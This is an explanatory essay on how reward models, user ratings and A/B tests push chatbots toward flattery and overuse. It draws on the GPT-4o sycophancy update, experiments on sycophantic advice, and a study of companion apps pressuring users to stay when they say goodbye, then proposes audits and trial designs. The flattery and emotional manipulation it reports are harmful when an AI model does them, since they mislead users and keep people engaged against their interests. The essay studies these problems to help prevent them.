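A chatbot starts as a model that can only continue a piece of text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company turns such a model into a product. Engineers first train it to imitate a large set of good replies. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If praise tends to score well, the model will produce more of it, even if nobody wrote a rule telling it to praise users.

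People can't score millions of replies by hand, so developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict what people would prefer. People see two replies to the same request and pick one. The reward model gives each reply a number, *r*, and training adjusts the numbers until they fit the picks. In the usual version,

*chance that people pick A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)*

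Equal scores mean that people are equally likely to pick either reply, and a one-point lead means that 73% pick the higher-scoring one. So if 73% of people prefer the more flattering of two replies, the reward model will score it about one point higher, whether or not the flattery benefits them.

Companies usually combine several signals, and the weights can change which reply scores higher. Suppose a frank reply scores 8 for quality and 5 for expected thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If quality has a weight of 0.9 and thumbs-up 0.1, the frank reply scores higher, by 7.7 to 6.3. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply does, by 7.2 to 6.8. The flattering reply scores higher whenever thumbs-up has more than a third of the weight.

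The bigger problem is that users rate replies before they feel the effects of overuse. When Joan gives a reply a thumbs-up at 11:40 p.m., she isn't tired yet, and her tiredness at seven the next morning never enters the data. Each reply may even deserve its thumbs-up, although she uses the system for an hour too long that evening.

### Choosing versions by return visits

Training produces many candidate versions. A company typically tries a few of them in an A/B test, which gives different versions to randomly chosen users and compares the results. If the company picks the version with the most return visits each time, the product will accumulate whatever makes people return.

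Meta has found a way to apply this standard before any user tries a new version. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes software that forecasts the result of an A/B test. It uses a model trained to predict from a conversation whether the user would start another session within six hours. Each candidate version answers the same 4,832 prepared cases, and the software combines these predictions with a few other facts about the candidate to forecast engagement. In eight later experiments, it forecast a clear rise or fall in 75 comparisons. The A/B tests confirmed 58 of these, and none of the other 17 showed a clear effect in the opposite direction.

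Meta uses the forecasts to decide which versions to test and which standing instructions to give the assistant. Li and colleagues state that the target "is not user welfare", that a return within six hours may or may not mean the assistant was useful, and that nobody should launch a product on this basis. But using the forecasts as a filter can still do harm, because a version that solves people's problems faster may get a poor forecast and never reach the human reviewers who could have seen its merits.

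### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. One of the changes was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Raising the weight on thumbs had a similar effect in the example above. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

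The update also did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression. It launched the update because of the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision.

OpenAI's account lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure, but doesn't report the usage results for this update. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times report for which Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, provides some of them. Four employees said that people in the test preferred this version's replies and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the version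 was too eager to keep the conversation going, but OpenAI gave the metrics more weight and released it. Neither account separates the influence of return rates from that of users' stated preferences, so OpenAI might have released the update even if it hadn't measured return rates.

The case is better evidence of a faulty test than of overuse. The update was available for only a few days, and OpenAI's most vocal users complained about the flattery immediately. People in the A/B test had liked a version that many others strongly disliked, perhaps because they saw only a few replies at a time and nobody had pointed out the flattery to them.

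OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems block future launches, even when A/B tests look good. But in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), the company says that although less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, it still tracks whether people return, because this "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". OpenAI was again inferring benefit from use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

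### Preferring the reply that helps less

Experiments confirm that people often prefer flattering advice, and that it can affect how they treat others. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who used the sycophantic model were 25% more convinced they were in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its replies 9% higher in quality and said they were more likely to use it again for similar problems.

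Nobody could check who had been at fault in those conflicts, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. In a companion experiment, Cheng and colleagues used invented disputes in which a large online community had judged the user in the wrong, and the effects were larger. The return figure is also based on intentions that participants stated minutes after the conversation, and people don't always do what they intend.

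In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer, assigning 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, many about something unwise they had done or were considering. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group felt better understood by the AI but ended up less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent no less time with others, and their mood was no worse. The difference in satisfaction is small and comes from an exploratory measure, so it needs to be replicated.

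In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels and picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic AI was the choice of 54.6%. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Participants chose after three short exchanges with each version, before they could have experienced any effect on their friendships. A company that runs a side-by-side comparison collects its votes equally early.

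### Ratings from real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found a similar pattern among users of the company's chatbot, Claude. They looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that might lead someone to believe something false, adopt a moral judgment that isn't really theirs, or hand over a decision that ought to reflect their own values. For example, a person might ask an AI whether their partner is abusive and accept the verdict, or send a break-up message exactly as the AI wrote it. Severe cases of even the most common kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations studied.

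The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. The rate was well below average when the text showed that someone had already acted on the AI's words, for instance by sending a message and regretting it. We should expect this if ratings miss harm that comes later, because in these cases the harm came before the rating. But people who had come to believe something false still gave more thumbs-up than average, presumably because they hadn't found out it was false, so waiting longer for a rating helps only if people notice the harm.

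These ratings come from people who chose to press a button, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different reply. The ratings also don't show how a trained reward model behaves, so Sharma and colleagues tested one. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, had a Claude model answer each one 32 times, and used a standard preference model to select the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets. If the preference model had favoured disempowering replies, they would have become more common among the selected answers as the sets grew, but their frequency didn't change much. Developers had trained this preference model to reward helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It evidently didn't just reproduce users' ratings, but it also did little to discourage disempowering replies.

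### A taste for flattery is not overuse

None of these experiments shows that anyone used an AI too much, because Ibrahim and colleagues fixed the number of conversations in advance and Cheng and colleagues arranged only one. A manager may prefer a chatbot that praises her emails, and the praise may make her emails worse, but she isn't overusing the chatbot if she spends ten minutes a week on it, as she intends. Someone else may overuse a blunt, accurate chatbot by staying up until three in the morning asking it about medieval shipping.

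The same caution applies to loyalty. According to Fortune (2026), when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, users protested, partly because they found its successor cold. About 0.1% of ChatGPT's users were still choosing GPT-4o every day. The protest is good evidence that the protesters wanted the model, perhaps even on reflection, but it doesn't show whether they spent more time with it than they meant to.

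A developer therefore needs to test for flattery and overuse separately. Cutting the praise might not change how the medieval enthusiast spends their nights, and a daily limit would not improve the manager's emails.

### When an app won't accept a goodbye

Use that continues after a goodbye is more direct evidence of overuse, because the user has said they intend to stop. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, this use is overrun.

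*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. Two people classified the replies. Some companions protested that the user was leaving too soon, some pleaded that they were lonely, and some hinted at a secret or a selfie the user would miss. A few role-played grabbing the user's arm.

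| App | Goodbyes that met emotional pressure |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%, the figure in most summaries of the research. Including Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, lowers the average to about 31%. Both figures are shares of staged goodbyes after very short chats. In three other sources, only 11.5% to 23.2% of real conversations contained a farewell, though farewells were more common in long ones.

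De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the pressure works by having 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave a randomly chosen reply, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. After a neutral goodbye from the companion, they stayed for 16 seconds on average. The most effective reply, a remark that there was one more thing to say before they left, kept them for 98 seconds, and the other kinds of pressure kept them for 42 to 63 seconds. The paper's headline claim that engagement rose up to 14-fold fits the number of messages, which rose from 0.23 to 3.6 per person, while the time they stayed rose about sixfold.

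Enjoyment doesn't explain why people stayed. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, those who got the "one more thing" reply expected to enjoy continuing about as much as those who got a neutral one, but they were much more curious (about 68 out of 100, against 51). In the first experiment, anger also led people to send more messages, as they argued or told the companion off. Of those who wrote back after a manipulative reply, about 75% repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. Staying longer without expecting more pleasure is what wanting without liking would look like, but ordinary curiosity and good manners can explain it without any craving.

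Eighty extra seconds is a small harm, and the participants were paid and had no history with the companion. The experiment doesn't show whether someone who says goodnight to the same companion every evening would learn to ignore the trick or find it harder to resist.

A company can't rely on complaints to find the worst of these replies. When other participants read the same exchanges, the pleading and arm-grabbing made them more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it. The "one more thing" reply, which kept people longest, had neither effect, even though participants recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A product team watching for cancellations would therefore be likely to keep it.

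It is unclear why the apps produce such replies. A designer may have asked for clingy characters, training on engagement may have favoured them, or the model may be imitating clingy characters from fiction. The cause matters little to the user. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, uses a definition of dark patterns that covers any interface that manipulates choices for the designer's benefit and at the user's expense, whatever the designer intended. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) proposes a narrower term, "relationship-based deceptive patterns", for designs that exploit people's impulse to look after a relationship. The polite goodbyes in the experiment are an example of that impulse.

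### Tests before release

Several benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, check for this kind of behaviour before release. INTIMA, from Hugging Face researchers, sorts a model's replies to emotional messages by whether they encourage companionship or maintain a boundary. DarkBench tests for several manipulative patterns, including attempts to retain users. Both date from 2025, and their published scores are for models that companies have since replaced.

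Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) score newer models in *EUDAIMONIA*. They object that DarkBench and similar tests rely largely on invented prompts, so they started from real messages people had sent to ChatGPT. They kept 322 of these and had AI models write 647 more in the same style. Another AI model then judged each reply against rules such as not flattering users, not claiming human experiences and not using "engagement hooks", meaning tactics that prolong a conversation or encourage return visits beyond what the user asked for.

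Among models released in September 2026, Grok 4.7 broke the rules in 13.8% of checks, GPT-6 Astra in 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 28.6%. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Qwen broke them in around 60%. Grok's rate had fallen from 67.3% over 19 months. More capable models did not reliably do better, and giving a model more time to reason made no difference.

The researchers built the test from cases in which at least one older model had broken a rule, so 13.8% is a failure rate on difficult cases, not the share of ordinary conversations that go wrong. The figure also combines results for nine rules, only one of which concerns engagement hooks. A company could improve its total score by making its chatbot sound less human, even if its engagement hooks got worse. For anyone worried about overuse, the score for that one rule is more useful than the total.

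The main test examines only a model's first reply. Huang and colleagues also tried 229 longer conversations, and failure rates rose to 20.1% for Grok 4.7 and 24.0% for GPT-6 Astra. They keep these conversations private so that developers can't train on them. Even these conversations have at most five turns, and the test doesn't cover notifications or support for time limits. No one has shown that people overuse a model less when it scores better. A chatbot could pass every check and still keep Joan up if what makes it hard to put down doesn't show in any single reply.

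A developer can easily test how its chatbot responds to goodbyes by copying the method of De Freitas and colleagues. If the chatbot doesn't pressure the user to stay in any of 200 staged farewells, the true rate under those conditions is probably below 1.5%. The developer should repeat the test after long conversations and with the chatbot's memory switched on, because a chatbot with stored details of someone's divorce could use them to pressure that person to stay.

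### Auditing the signals

Before using any signal to train a model or choose between versions, a developer should ask:

1. When do people give it, and which costs come later?
2. Would it rise if people stayed longer than they meant to?
3. Would it fall if the product solved their problem sooner?
4. Whose experience does it leave out, such as people who never rate anything or have already quit?
5. How much weight does it have once everything is combined, and what can overrule it?

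The GPT-4o update is the reason for the last question, since its ingredients had looked fine one at a time.

| Signal | How it can mislead | A check |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up on a reply | People rate before the cost arrives | Ask a random sample again the next day |
| Choice between two replies | The flattering one is nicer to read | Have someone with no stake in the matter judge the advice |
| Reward model's score | It reproduces the raters' tastes | Score pairs of identical replies, one with a plea to stay added |
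| Predicted return within hours | A complete answer may look like a failure | See how it scores requests that the chatbot fully resolved |
| Return rate in an A/B test | Craving and usefulness both bring people back | Count people who quit, run the test for months, and measure overrun |

Checking the reward model is quickest because it needs no users. If adding "Wait, don't go yet" to a goodbye raises the average score, further training will likely produce more goodbyes like that.

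This example of how the final decision might go uses invented numbers. A company compares its current chatbot, A, with a new version, B, for eight weeks. It randomly assigns 10,000 adults to each and includes those who stop using it in the results. Every morning it asks people how many minutes they would like to spend on the chatbot that day. At the end, 2,000 people in each group who were already using the chatbot to study take a test without AI.

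| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies rated thumbs-up | 80% | 84% |
| Users who return the next day | 40% | 45% |
| Minutes used per day | 20 | 26 |
| Minutes planned that morning | 18 | 18 |
| Goodbyes followed by more chat | 12% | 31% |
| Unaided test score, out of 100 | 70 | 67 |

A team that saw only the first three rows would release B. But before the trial, the company had published a rule that it would reject a new version if people both overran their own plans by more than before and did worse on the unaided test, with each difference clearly larger than 0.1 standard deviations. The two measures represent different standards of welfare, and the unaided test doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the chatbot.

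People overran by two minutes a day with A and eight with B, a difference of six minutes. Test scores fell by three points. If individual results on both measures have a standard deviation of 15, the 95% confidence intervals are about 5.6 to 6.4 minutes for the extra overrun and about 2.1 to 3.9 points for the fall in scores. Both intervals are above the threshold of 1.5, so the company should reject B.

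If B had raised the test scores to 73, it would have passed the rule, and approving it could be the right decision. Like Kleinberg's funnier history chatbot, B might be worth more to people even though they stay longer than they planned. The company would still need to find out why so many of them kept chatting after they had said goodbye.

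## Changing the product and testing the change

A company that rejects a new version because users kept chatting after saying goodbye still has to decide what to build instead. The right change depends on why people use the product more than is good for them. A time limit, the obvious change, would not help a woman who asks ChatGPT for a soup recipe instead of ringing her sister.

| Cause | Change to try | Why another remedy might fail |
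|---|---|---|
| Self-control problem: Joan means to stop at half past eleven and doesn't | A limit that she sets in advance | She already knows how tired she will be, so a warning tells her little |
| Naivety: a user expects to chat for 20 minutes a night and chats for 50 | His own predictions next to his actual use | He sees no need for a limit, so he won't set one |
| Biased training signals: flattering replies collect more thumbs-up | Training on judgements that people make later | A limit makes the conversations shorter but no less flattering |
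| Attachment: a user can't settle without saying goodnight to a companion | A less relationship-seeking manner | The goodnight takes two minutes and fits inside any limit |
| Displaced contact: a chatbot answers what a sister used to | Prompts towards other people | Nobody is failing to resist anything |

The remedy for naivety is the least certain of these. A weekly usage report probably isn't enough, since people in the 2020 social media experiment underestimated their use even after such a reminder. Showing people how wrong their last prediction was might work better, but that is a guess.

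A company also has to decide which features to change. Allcott and colleagues suggest separating features that are merely engaging from those that people use in the moment but would choose in advance not to have. A developer can ask users directly which features they would turn off. If Joan, asked on a Sunday afternoon, would switch off the evening notification but keep the voice mode, the notification is the better candidate for removal, even if both add ten minutes to her night.

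### How strict should a limit be?

A limit that Joan can't lift will sometimes stop her when she has a good reason to go on, but if she can lift it with one tap, she will do so whenever she is tempted. *Commitment vs Flexibility*, by Amador, Werning and Angeletos, analyses the same trade-off in saving. Flexibility is valuable because people expect to learn more about their needs later, and commitment is valuable because they also expect to be tempted.

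The 2020 experiment tested this trade-off. When people reached a limit, the app closed and offered a "snooze", for which they entered how many more minutes they wanted. The researchers randomly divided the limit group into five. One group could resume at once, three had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and the fifth couldn't extend the limit that day.

A short wait could work because temptation may apply only to what is about to happen. In slides on short videos from May 2026, Bao gives this idea a simple form. At minute *t*, a person values a video at a later minute *τ* as

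*x + κ if τ < t + χ, and x otherwise*

where *x* is its true value, *κ* is the temptation and *χ* is how far ahead the temptation reaches. If *χ* is ten minutes, a video that can't start for 20 minutes is worth only *x* to someone deciding now, so they decide without temptation.

Suppose Omar reaches his limit an hour before bed. On 27 nights a month, more history chat would do him $1 of harm an hour, but temptation makes him overvalue the next ten minutes by $1.50 an hour. He therefore keeps asking for any chat that falls within those ten minutes. With a 2-minute wait, he gets eight minutes of chat out of every ten. On the other three nights he is preparing a talk, and the chatbot is worth $3 an hour to him.

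| Wait before an override | Extra chat on an ordinary night | Monthly loss from temptation | Monthly loss on the useful nights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 minutes | $27.00 | $0 | $27.00 |
| 2 minutes | 48 minutes | $21.60 | $0.30 | $21.90 |
| 5 minutes | 30 minutes | $13.50 | $0.75 | $14.25 |
| 20 minutes | 0 minutes | $0 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| No override | 0 minutes | $0 | $9.00 | $9.00 |

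The 20-minute wait is best here because it outlasts the temptation and still lets Omar prepare his talk. But the ranking depends on numbers that nobody has measured for chatbots. If he had a good reason to continue on 12 nights a month, the 5-minute and 20-minute waits would each cost him $12. If he were tempted by chat as far as half an hour away, the 20-minute wait would allow 20 minutes of chat a night and cost him $12 in all, and the limit with no override would be best.

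The real results for the five groups haven't been published. In June 2026, Allcott and colleagues listed the follow-up paper, *Flexibility through Delay* (with Peter Maxted and Carl Meyer), as in preparation. They gave no figures for the individual delays and described the right amount of friction as an open question.

Even the full results may not settle it. The limit group had 1,150 people, or about 230 for each version. By the sample size formula for the developer's trial, a plain comparison of two versions can reliably detect a difference of about 0.26 standard deviations, or about 24 minutes of daily use. That is as large as the total effect of the limits. If people's earlier use explains two-thirds of the variance in their use, adjusting for it lowers the detectable difference to about 14 minutes. The experiment could probably distinguish a useless limit from a very effective one, but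 not a 2-minute wait from a 5-minute one.

The online appendix by Allcott and colleagues reports that 93% to 95% of people in each group completed the last survey, with no significant difference between groups. So the strictest limits didn't drive many people out of the study. But the people who had these limits were paid to stay, and all of them could switch the limits off permanently, which about 4% did.

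### Evidence on friction from other tools

*SwitchTube* (2026) proposes limits whose strictness users can adapt. According to its summary of earlier research, self-control tools generally cut screen time more when they enforce limits more strictly or add more friction. However, a larger cut in screen time doesn't necessarily mean a greater benefit to users, because permanently locking everyone out would produce the largest cut.

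The phone app one sec asks people to take a breath and wait briefly before a chosen app opens, then offers to close it. According to My Teens World, a website for parents, a six-week field study of 280 people found that they backed out about 36% of the time, and by the end tried to open the apps 37% less often than in the first week. The offer to close the app mattered more than the wait. But the 37% drop compares people with their own first week, when they had just decided to cut down, and some of them might have cut down without one sec.

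Limits can also backfire. The newsletter *Are screen time limits backfiring?* describes experiments in which people who set a limit went on to spend more time, perhaps because they treated the limit as an allowance. Very low limits were the exception. In the last experiment, people assigned to choose a limit of 10 to 40 seconds for a short task spent less time than people with no limit. These experiments used tasks of a few minutes, whereas the 2020 limits ran for weeks and closed the app, so both sets of results can be right. The newsletter's experiments suggest that a chatbot company shouldn't suggest a two-hour limit to someone who uses the product for one hour.

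People may also pick the wrong commitment. John argues in *When Commitment Fails* that people who misjudge their own self-control can choose a contract too weak to make them follow through, and then suffer its downsides without getting its benefits. She finds that people often choose badly. Failing to keep to a chatbot limit usually does little harm, perhaps a wasted wait and some annoyance. The harm is greater if the company charges a penalty for breaking the limit, so it shouldn't charge one.

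Unlike a phone's operating system, a chatbot can restrict some kinds of conversation while allowing others. Joan could block role-play and small talk from 11:30 p.m. and still ask at 2 a.m. what to do about a child's fever. Nobody should have to wait 20 minutes for that answer. But a lonely user can phrase almost anything as an urgent question, so the company would have to measure how often people use the exemption to get around the limit.

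### Break reminders

OpenAI began showing break reminders in ChatGPT in August 2025. During a long session, a small window tells users that they have been chatting a while and asks whether it is a good time for a break. The sample window that OpenAI published has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", neither of which plainly ends the session. If the one sec result carries over, adding a button that closes the chat would have a larger effect than the reminder itself.

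OpenAI promised to keep adjusting when the reminders appear, but its announcement contains no data on whether users take the breaks or feel better as a result. For now, the case for reminders in chatbots rests mainly on analogy and on models such as the one by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which a pause helps people stop.

The timing of a prompt probably matters a good deal. *FocusBuddy* (2026) tested a virtual pet on a water bottle that prompts desk workers to drink and move about. The most common complaint, from 8 of the 20 participants, was that prompts arrived while they were concentrating. One person ignored two prompts while working on a hard problem, then acted on a third that came just after solving it. Participants could skip a prompt, but the pet looked sad when they did, and one said this made a ten-minute delay feel like a penalty. An AI companion that sulked when its user took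 or refused a break would repeat this mistake in a worse form.

A chatbot can often detect when a request is finished, so a developer could compare reminders to stop at that moment with reminders after an hour of use. Someone who has just got working code may be glad to stop, but the same reminder one message earlier is a nuisance because the code doesn't work yet.

Companies might even want reminders for selfish reasons. Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, borrow equations that ecologists use for predators and prey. A person's rate of asking for content, *λ*, feeds on their interest, *z*, and uses it up:

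*dλ/dt = −αλ + βzλ(1 − p)*

*dz/dt = γz(1 − z) − δzλ(1 − p)*

Here *p* is the share of requests that the system answers with a suggested break. Visits fade at the rate *α* without good content, and *β* measures how strongly content brings people back. Interest recovers at the rate *γ* and drains at the rate *δ*. Suppose *β* is four times *α*, and *γ* equals *δ*. Without breaks, the visit rate *λ* settles at 0.75. If the system suggests a break in response to half of all requests, interest recovers and *λ* settles at 1. The person comes back a third more often but sees a third less content, because only half of the requests produce any.

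Saig and Rosenfeld tested their method on simulated users built from two real datasets, so it hasn't been shown to work on actual people. The method is also designed to increase engagement, and the schedule that brings users back most often may not be the one that benefits them most.

### Endings and defaults

The clearest change to how conversations end is to remove what does harm. A company can train its chatbot to return a goodbye plainly, without the pressure that kept people talking in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, and to stop adding a reflexive question to the end of a finished answer. The experiment doesn't show that better goodbyes cut total use, because it followed each person for only one conversation, and people who leave more easily might come back soon after.

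Defaults have large effects elsewhere, as in Meta's test of hidden like counts. A chatbot company could start new accounts with notifications off, or ask every new user to choose a limit, with "no limit" as one of the answers. Asking seems better than imposing a default limit. Allcott and colleagues report that about 42% of participants in the 2020 experiment did not want to change their phone use, and a default limit would interrupt all of them to help the rest. Evidence on how chatbot users respond to such defaults is missing, and the like counts are a poor guide because people lose almost nothing by keeping them hidden.

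### Training on later judgements

Changing what users see at the end of a session leaves the training signal alone. If people rate replies before the cost arrives, the direct correction is to ask them afterwards. For overuse, the question should concern the whole session rather than one reply. A developer could proceed like this:

1. Pick sessions at random and ask the user the next afternoon, outside the app, whether they are glad they spent the time that way.
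2. Train a model to predict the answer from the conversation and its timing.
3. Use the prediction as part of the reward when training the chatbot.
4. Keep asking new users, in case the chatbot learns to hold conversations that the predictor overrates.

The first problem is that the users who answer may not be representative. Suppose half of 1,000 users are glad they had the session and half regret it, but 50% of the glad ones reply and only 20% of the others. The company gets 250 favourable answers and 100 unfavourable ones, so 71% of users appear to be glad. Paying a random sample to answer would help, and so would contacting people who have stopped using the product. The predictions may also be poor, as one social media platform found with its own surveys.

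Another approach is to let people see an outcome before they rate. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that people who rate advice on the spot have to guess how it will turn out, and a model can raise its ratings by making them more optimistic. For example, a shopper who is told that a product has the feature they want may rate the advice highly, then discover after buying the product that the feature is missing. Their method simulates a plausible outcome and shows it to the rater before asking for a rating. In tests on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses, models trained this way served people better than models trained on immediate ratings, including in evaluations with human participants.

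The method saves time because nobody had to wait for real consequences. But a bad month is harder to simulate than a bad purchase. It would take a very good simulation to show Joan what thirty late nights will do to her, and she might not believe it.

The ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied suggest that a later judgement corrects only the harms that people notice. Someone deeply attached to an AI companion may also be just as glad of a late-night conversation the next afternoon. For losses of skill, a test score is a better target than any rating, even a delayed one.

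### Cooler models and the protests

To reduce attachment, a developer can make the chatbot less warm. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, attachment was strongest at a moderate level of warmth, so making a very warm model slightly less warm might increase attachment. Companies rarely control warmth as finely as that trial did. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post from inside OpenAI, explains that a model's behaviour comes partly from deliberate design decisions and partly from how those decisions generalise, with some unintended results.

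Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI also trained a version of ChatGPT, released on 3 October 2025, to encourage contact with real people and professional help when someone shows signs of relying on it as a main source of emotional support. In OpenAI's own evaluations and clinicians' reviews, this version gave 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the desired behaviour. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports that OpenAI is adding emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models.

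These figures measure what the model writes, not whether anyone rang a friend. A model trained to spot emotional reliance also wouldn't flag a request for a soup recipe, even though that request may replace a call to a sister. A developer could try an occasional suggestion, such as asking whether anyone in the family makes a good lentil soup. Doing this on every request would be unbearable, but a randomised trial could easily test whether doing it once a week helps, with contact between people as the outcome.

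Users may object strongly to a less warm model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but complaints led it to restore the older model for paying users within days. Users protested again when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o for good in February 2026. The small share of users who still chose the model every day could have been about 800,000 people, based on ChatGPT's weekly user count in late 2025.

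OpenAI may have taken away something good. Some people wrote better with GPT-4o or found it easier to talk to, and they complained as customers often do when they lose a favourite product. The distress may also have been a symptom of attachment that a careful company should want to reduce. The protests are consistent with both explanations, and both can apply to the same person. For example, a widow who misses her AI companion has lost something, whether or not it was keeping her at home.

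OpenAI could have learned more by withdrawing the model in stages. It could have asked regular users to volunteer, then randomly assigned half to lose GPT-4o in February and half in May. Comparing the two groups' sleep, loneliness and time with other people would have shown how losing the model affected them. OpenAI could also have had users compare replies from the old and new models without labels. Those who couldn't tell which replies were GPT-4o's may have been missing its name and their shared history with it, which a company can preserve more easily than a whole model. Whatever the results, OpenAI could easily have given users long notice and saved their conversations.

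### What developers say they aim for

OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also said that it had changed how it uses feedback since the sycophantic GPT-4o update and was working on ways to measure long-term usefulness. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, explains its public rules for how its models should behave. One section, headed "No other objectives", commits the models to benefiting the user and rules out pursuing revenue or time on site that doesn't benefit the user.

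The qualification matters because someone has to decide when time spent with the model is beneficial. The rules also apply only to what a model tries to do in a conversation. They don't bind the people who choose between finished versions, who reportedly had a growth target for daily users. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledges that the models in use don't yet fully reflect it.

Anthropic applies a different standard, informed reflection, to its Claude models. In the constitution it published for them in January 2026, Anthropic writes that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is, and that relying on Claude is fine if the user would endorse this on reflection. The aim is sound, but it is hard to tell during a conversation what someone would endorse next week, so Anthropic would need to ask users outside the conversation to find out whether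 Claude meets the standard.

Character.AI made the most drastic change. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November, and that until then it would cap them at two hours a day and then less. A ban leaves no room to trade off commitment against flexibility, but there are reasons to protect children before the evidence is perfect. Because the rule applied to every minor at about the same time, there was no comparison group, so nobody can tell from it whether the teenagers slept more, saw more of their friends or moved to another companion app.

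### Will careful companies lose their users?

A company that helps people to leave may lose them to a rival that doesn't. OpenAI's rules, by contrast, rely on competition to protect users. They give wide latitude to outside developers who build products on its models, because OpenAI trusts that those who restrict their users too much "will be less competitive in an open market". That is reasonable if users choose products for what they want on reflection. But if they choose on impulse at eleven at night, an app with a 20-minute wait may lose users to one that pleads with them to stay.

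But there is evidence that restraint can increase use over a longer period. In the tests at YouTube and Facebook, low-quality content held people only for a while, and Acland and Chow's players kept playing for more weeks when they could limit themselves. A hypothetical example shows how a short test can miss this. One version of a chatbot holds people for 26 minutes a day and loses 3% of them each month, while another holds them for 20 minutes and loses 2%. An average user stays about 33 months with the first and 50 with the second, for a total of about 430 and 500 hours. A two-week test would show only the extra six minutes a day.

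A company's incentives also depend on how it earns money. A flat-fee subscriber who chats less costs less to serve, so a company funded by subscriptions should prefer 50 months of moderate use. A company that sells advertising or charges by the message has more reason to want the extra minutes.

None of the retention evidence comes from chatbots, and it may not apply to companion chatbots, where the worry is greatest. Low-quality videos eventually drive people away, but someone who can't calm down without a companion may never leave or use it less, even if the company neglects their welfare. For a coding assistant that pads its answers, fixing the problem is probably good for both the user and the business. A developer of companions should expect to lose some revenue by protecting users' welfare, and should decide beforehand how much it will accept losing.

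### A test plan for a change

Suppose a company wants to add usage limits that users can override only after a ten-minute wait. It recruits 6,000 adults who use its chatbot for pleasure and randomly assigns them to three groups of 2,000 for 12 weeks. The first group keeps the current product as a control. The second goes through a guided set-up that asks them to set a limit, which they can override at once. The third has the same set-up but with the wait. Including the second group lets the company separate the effect of the wait from the effect of being asked to set a limit.

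Before the trial, the company publishes one main outcome, the time people spend on chatbots beyond what they planned that morning. It also lists the harms the change might cause, such as more loneliness, abandoned tasks, and times when someone needed the chatbot and couldn't get in. The change passes if unplanned time clearly falls by more than 0.1 standard deviations and no harm rises by that much. If the result for any harm is inconclusive, the company runs a larger trial.

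**Switching.** The main outcome has to cover every chatbot on every device, because users may switch to a rival. Volunteers can share their phones' screen-time records, and the company can ask about laptops, as Allcott and colleagues asked about other devices in 2020. If overrun falls by 12 minutes a day on the company's own chatbot but rises by 7 on rivals, the true improvement is 5 minutes, though the company's own logs would show 12. With a standard deviation of 30 minutes, the confidence interval for the true improvement runs from about 3.1 to 6.9 minutes, just above the threshold of 3.

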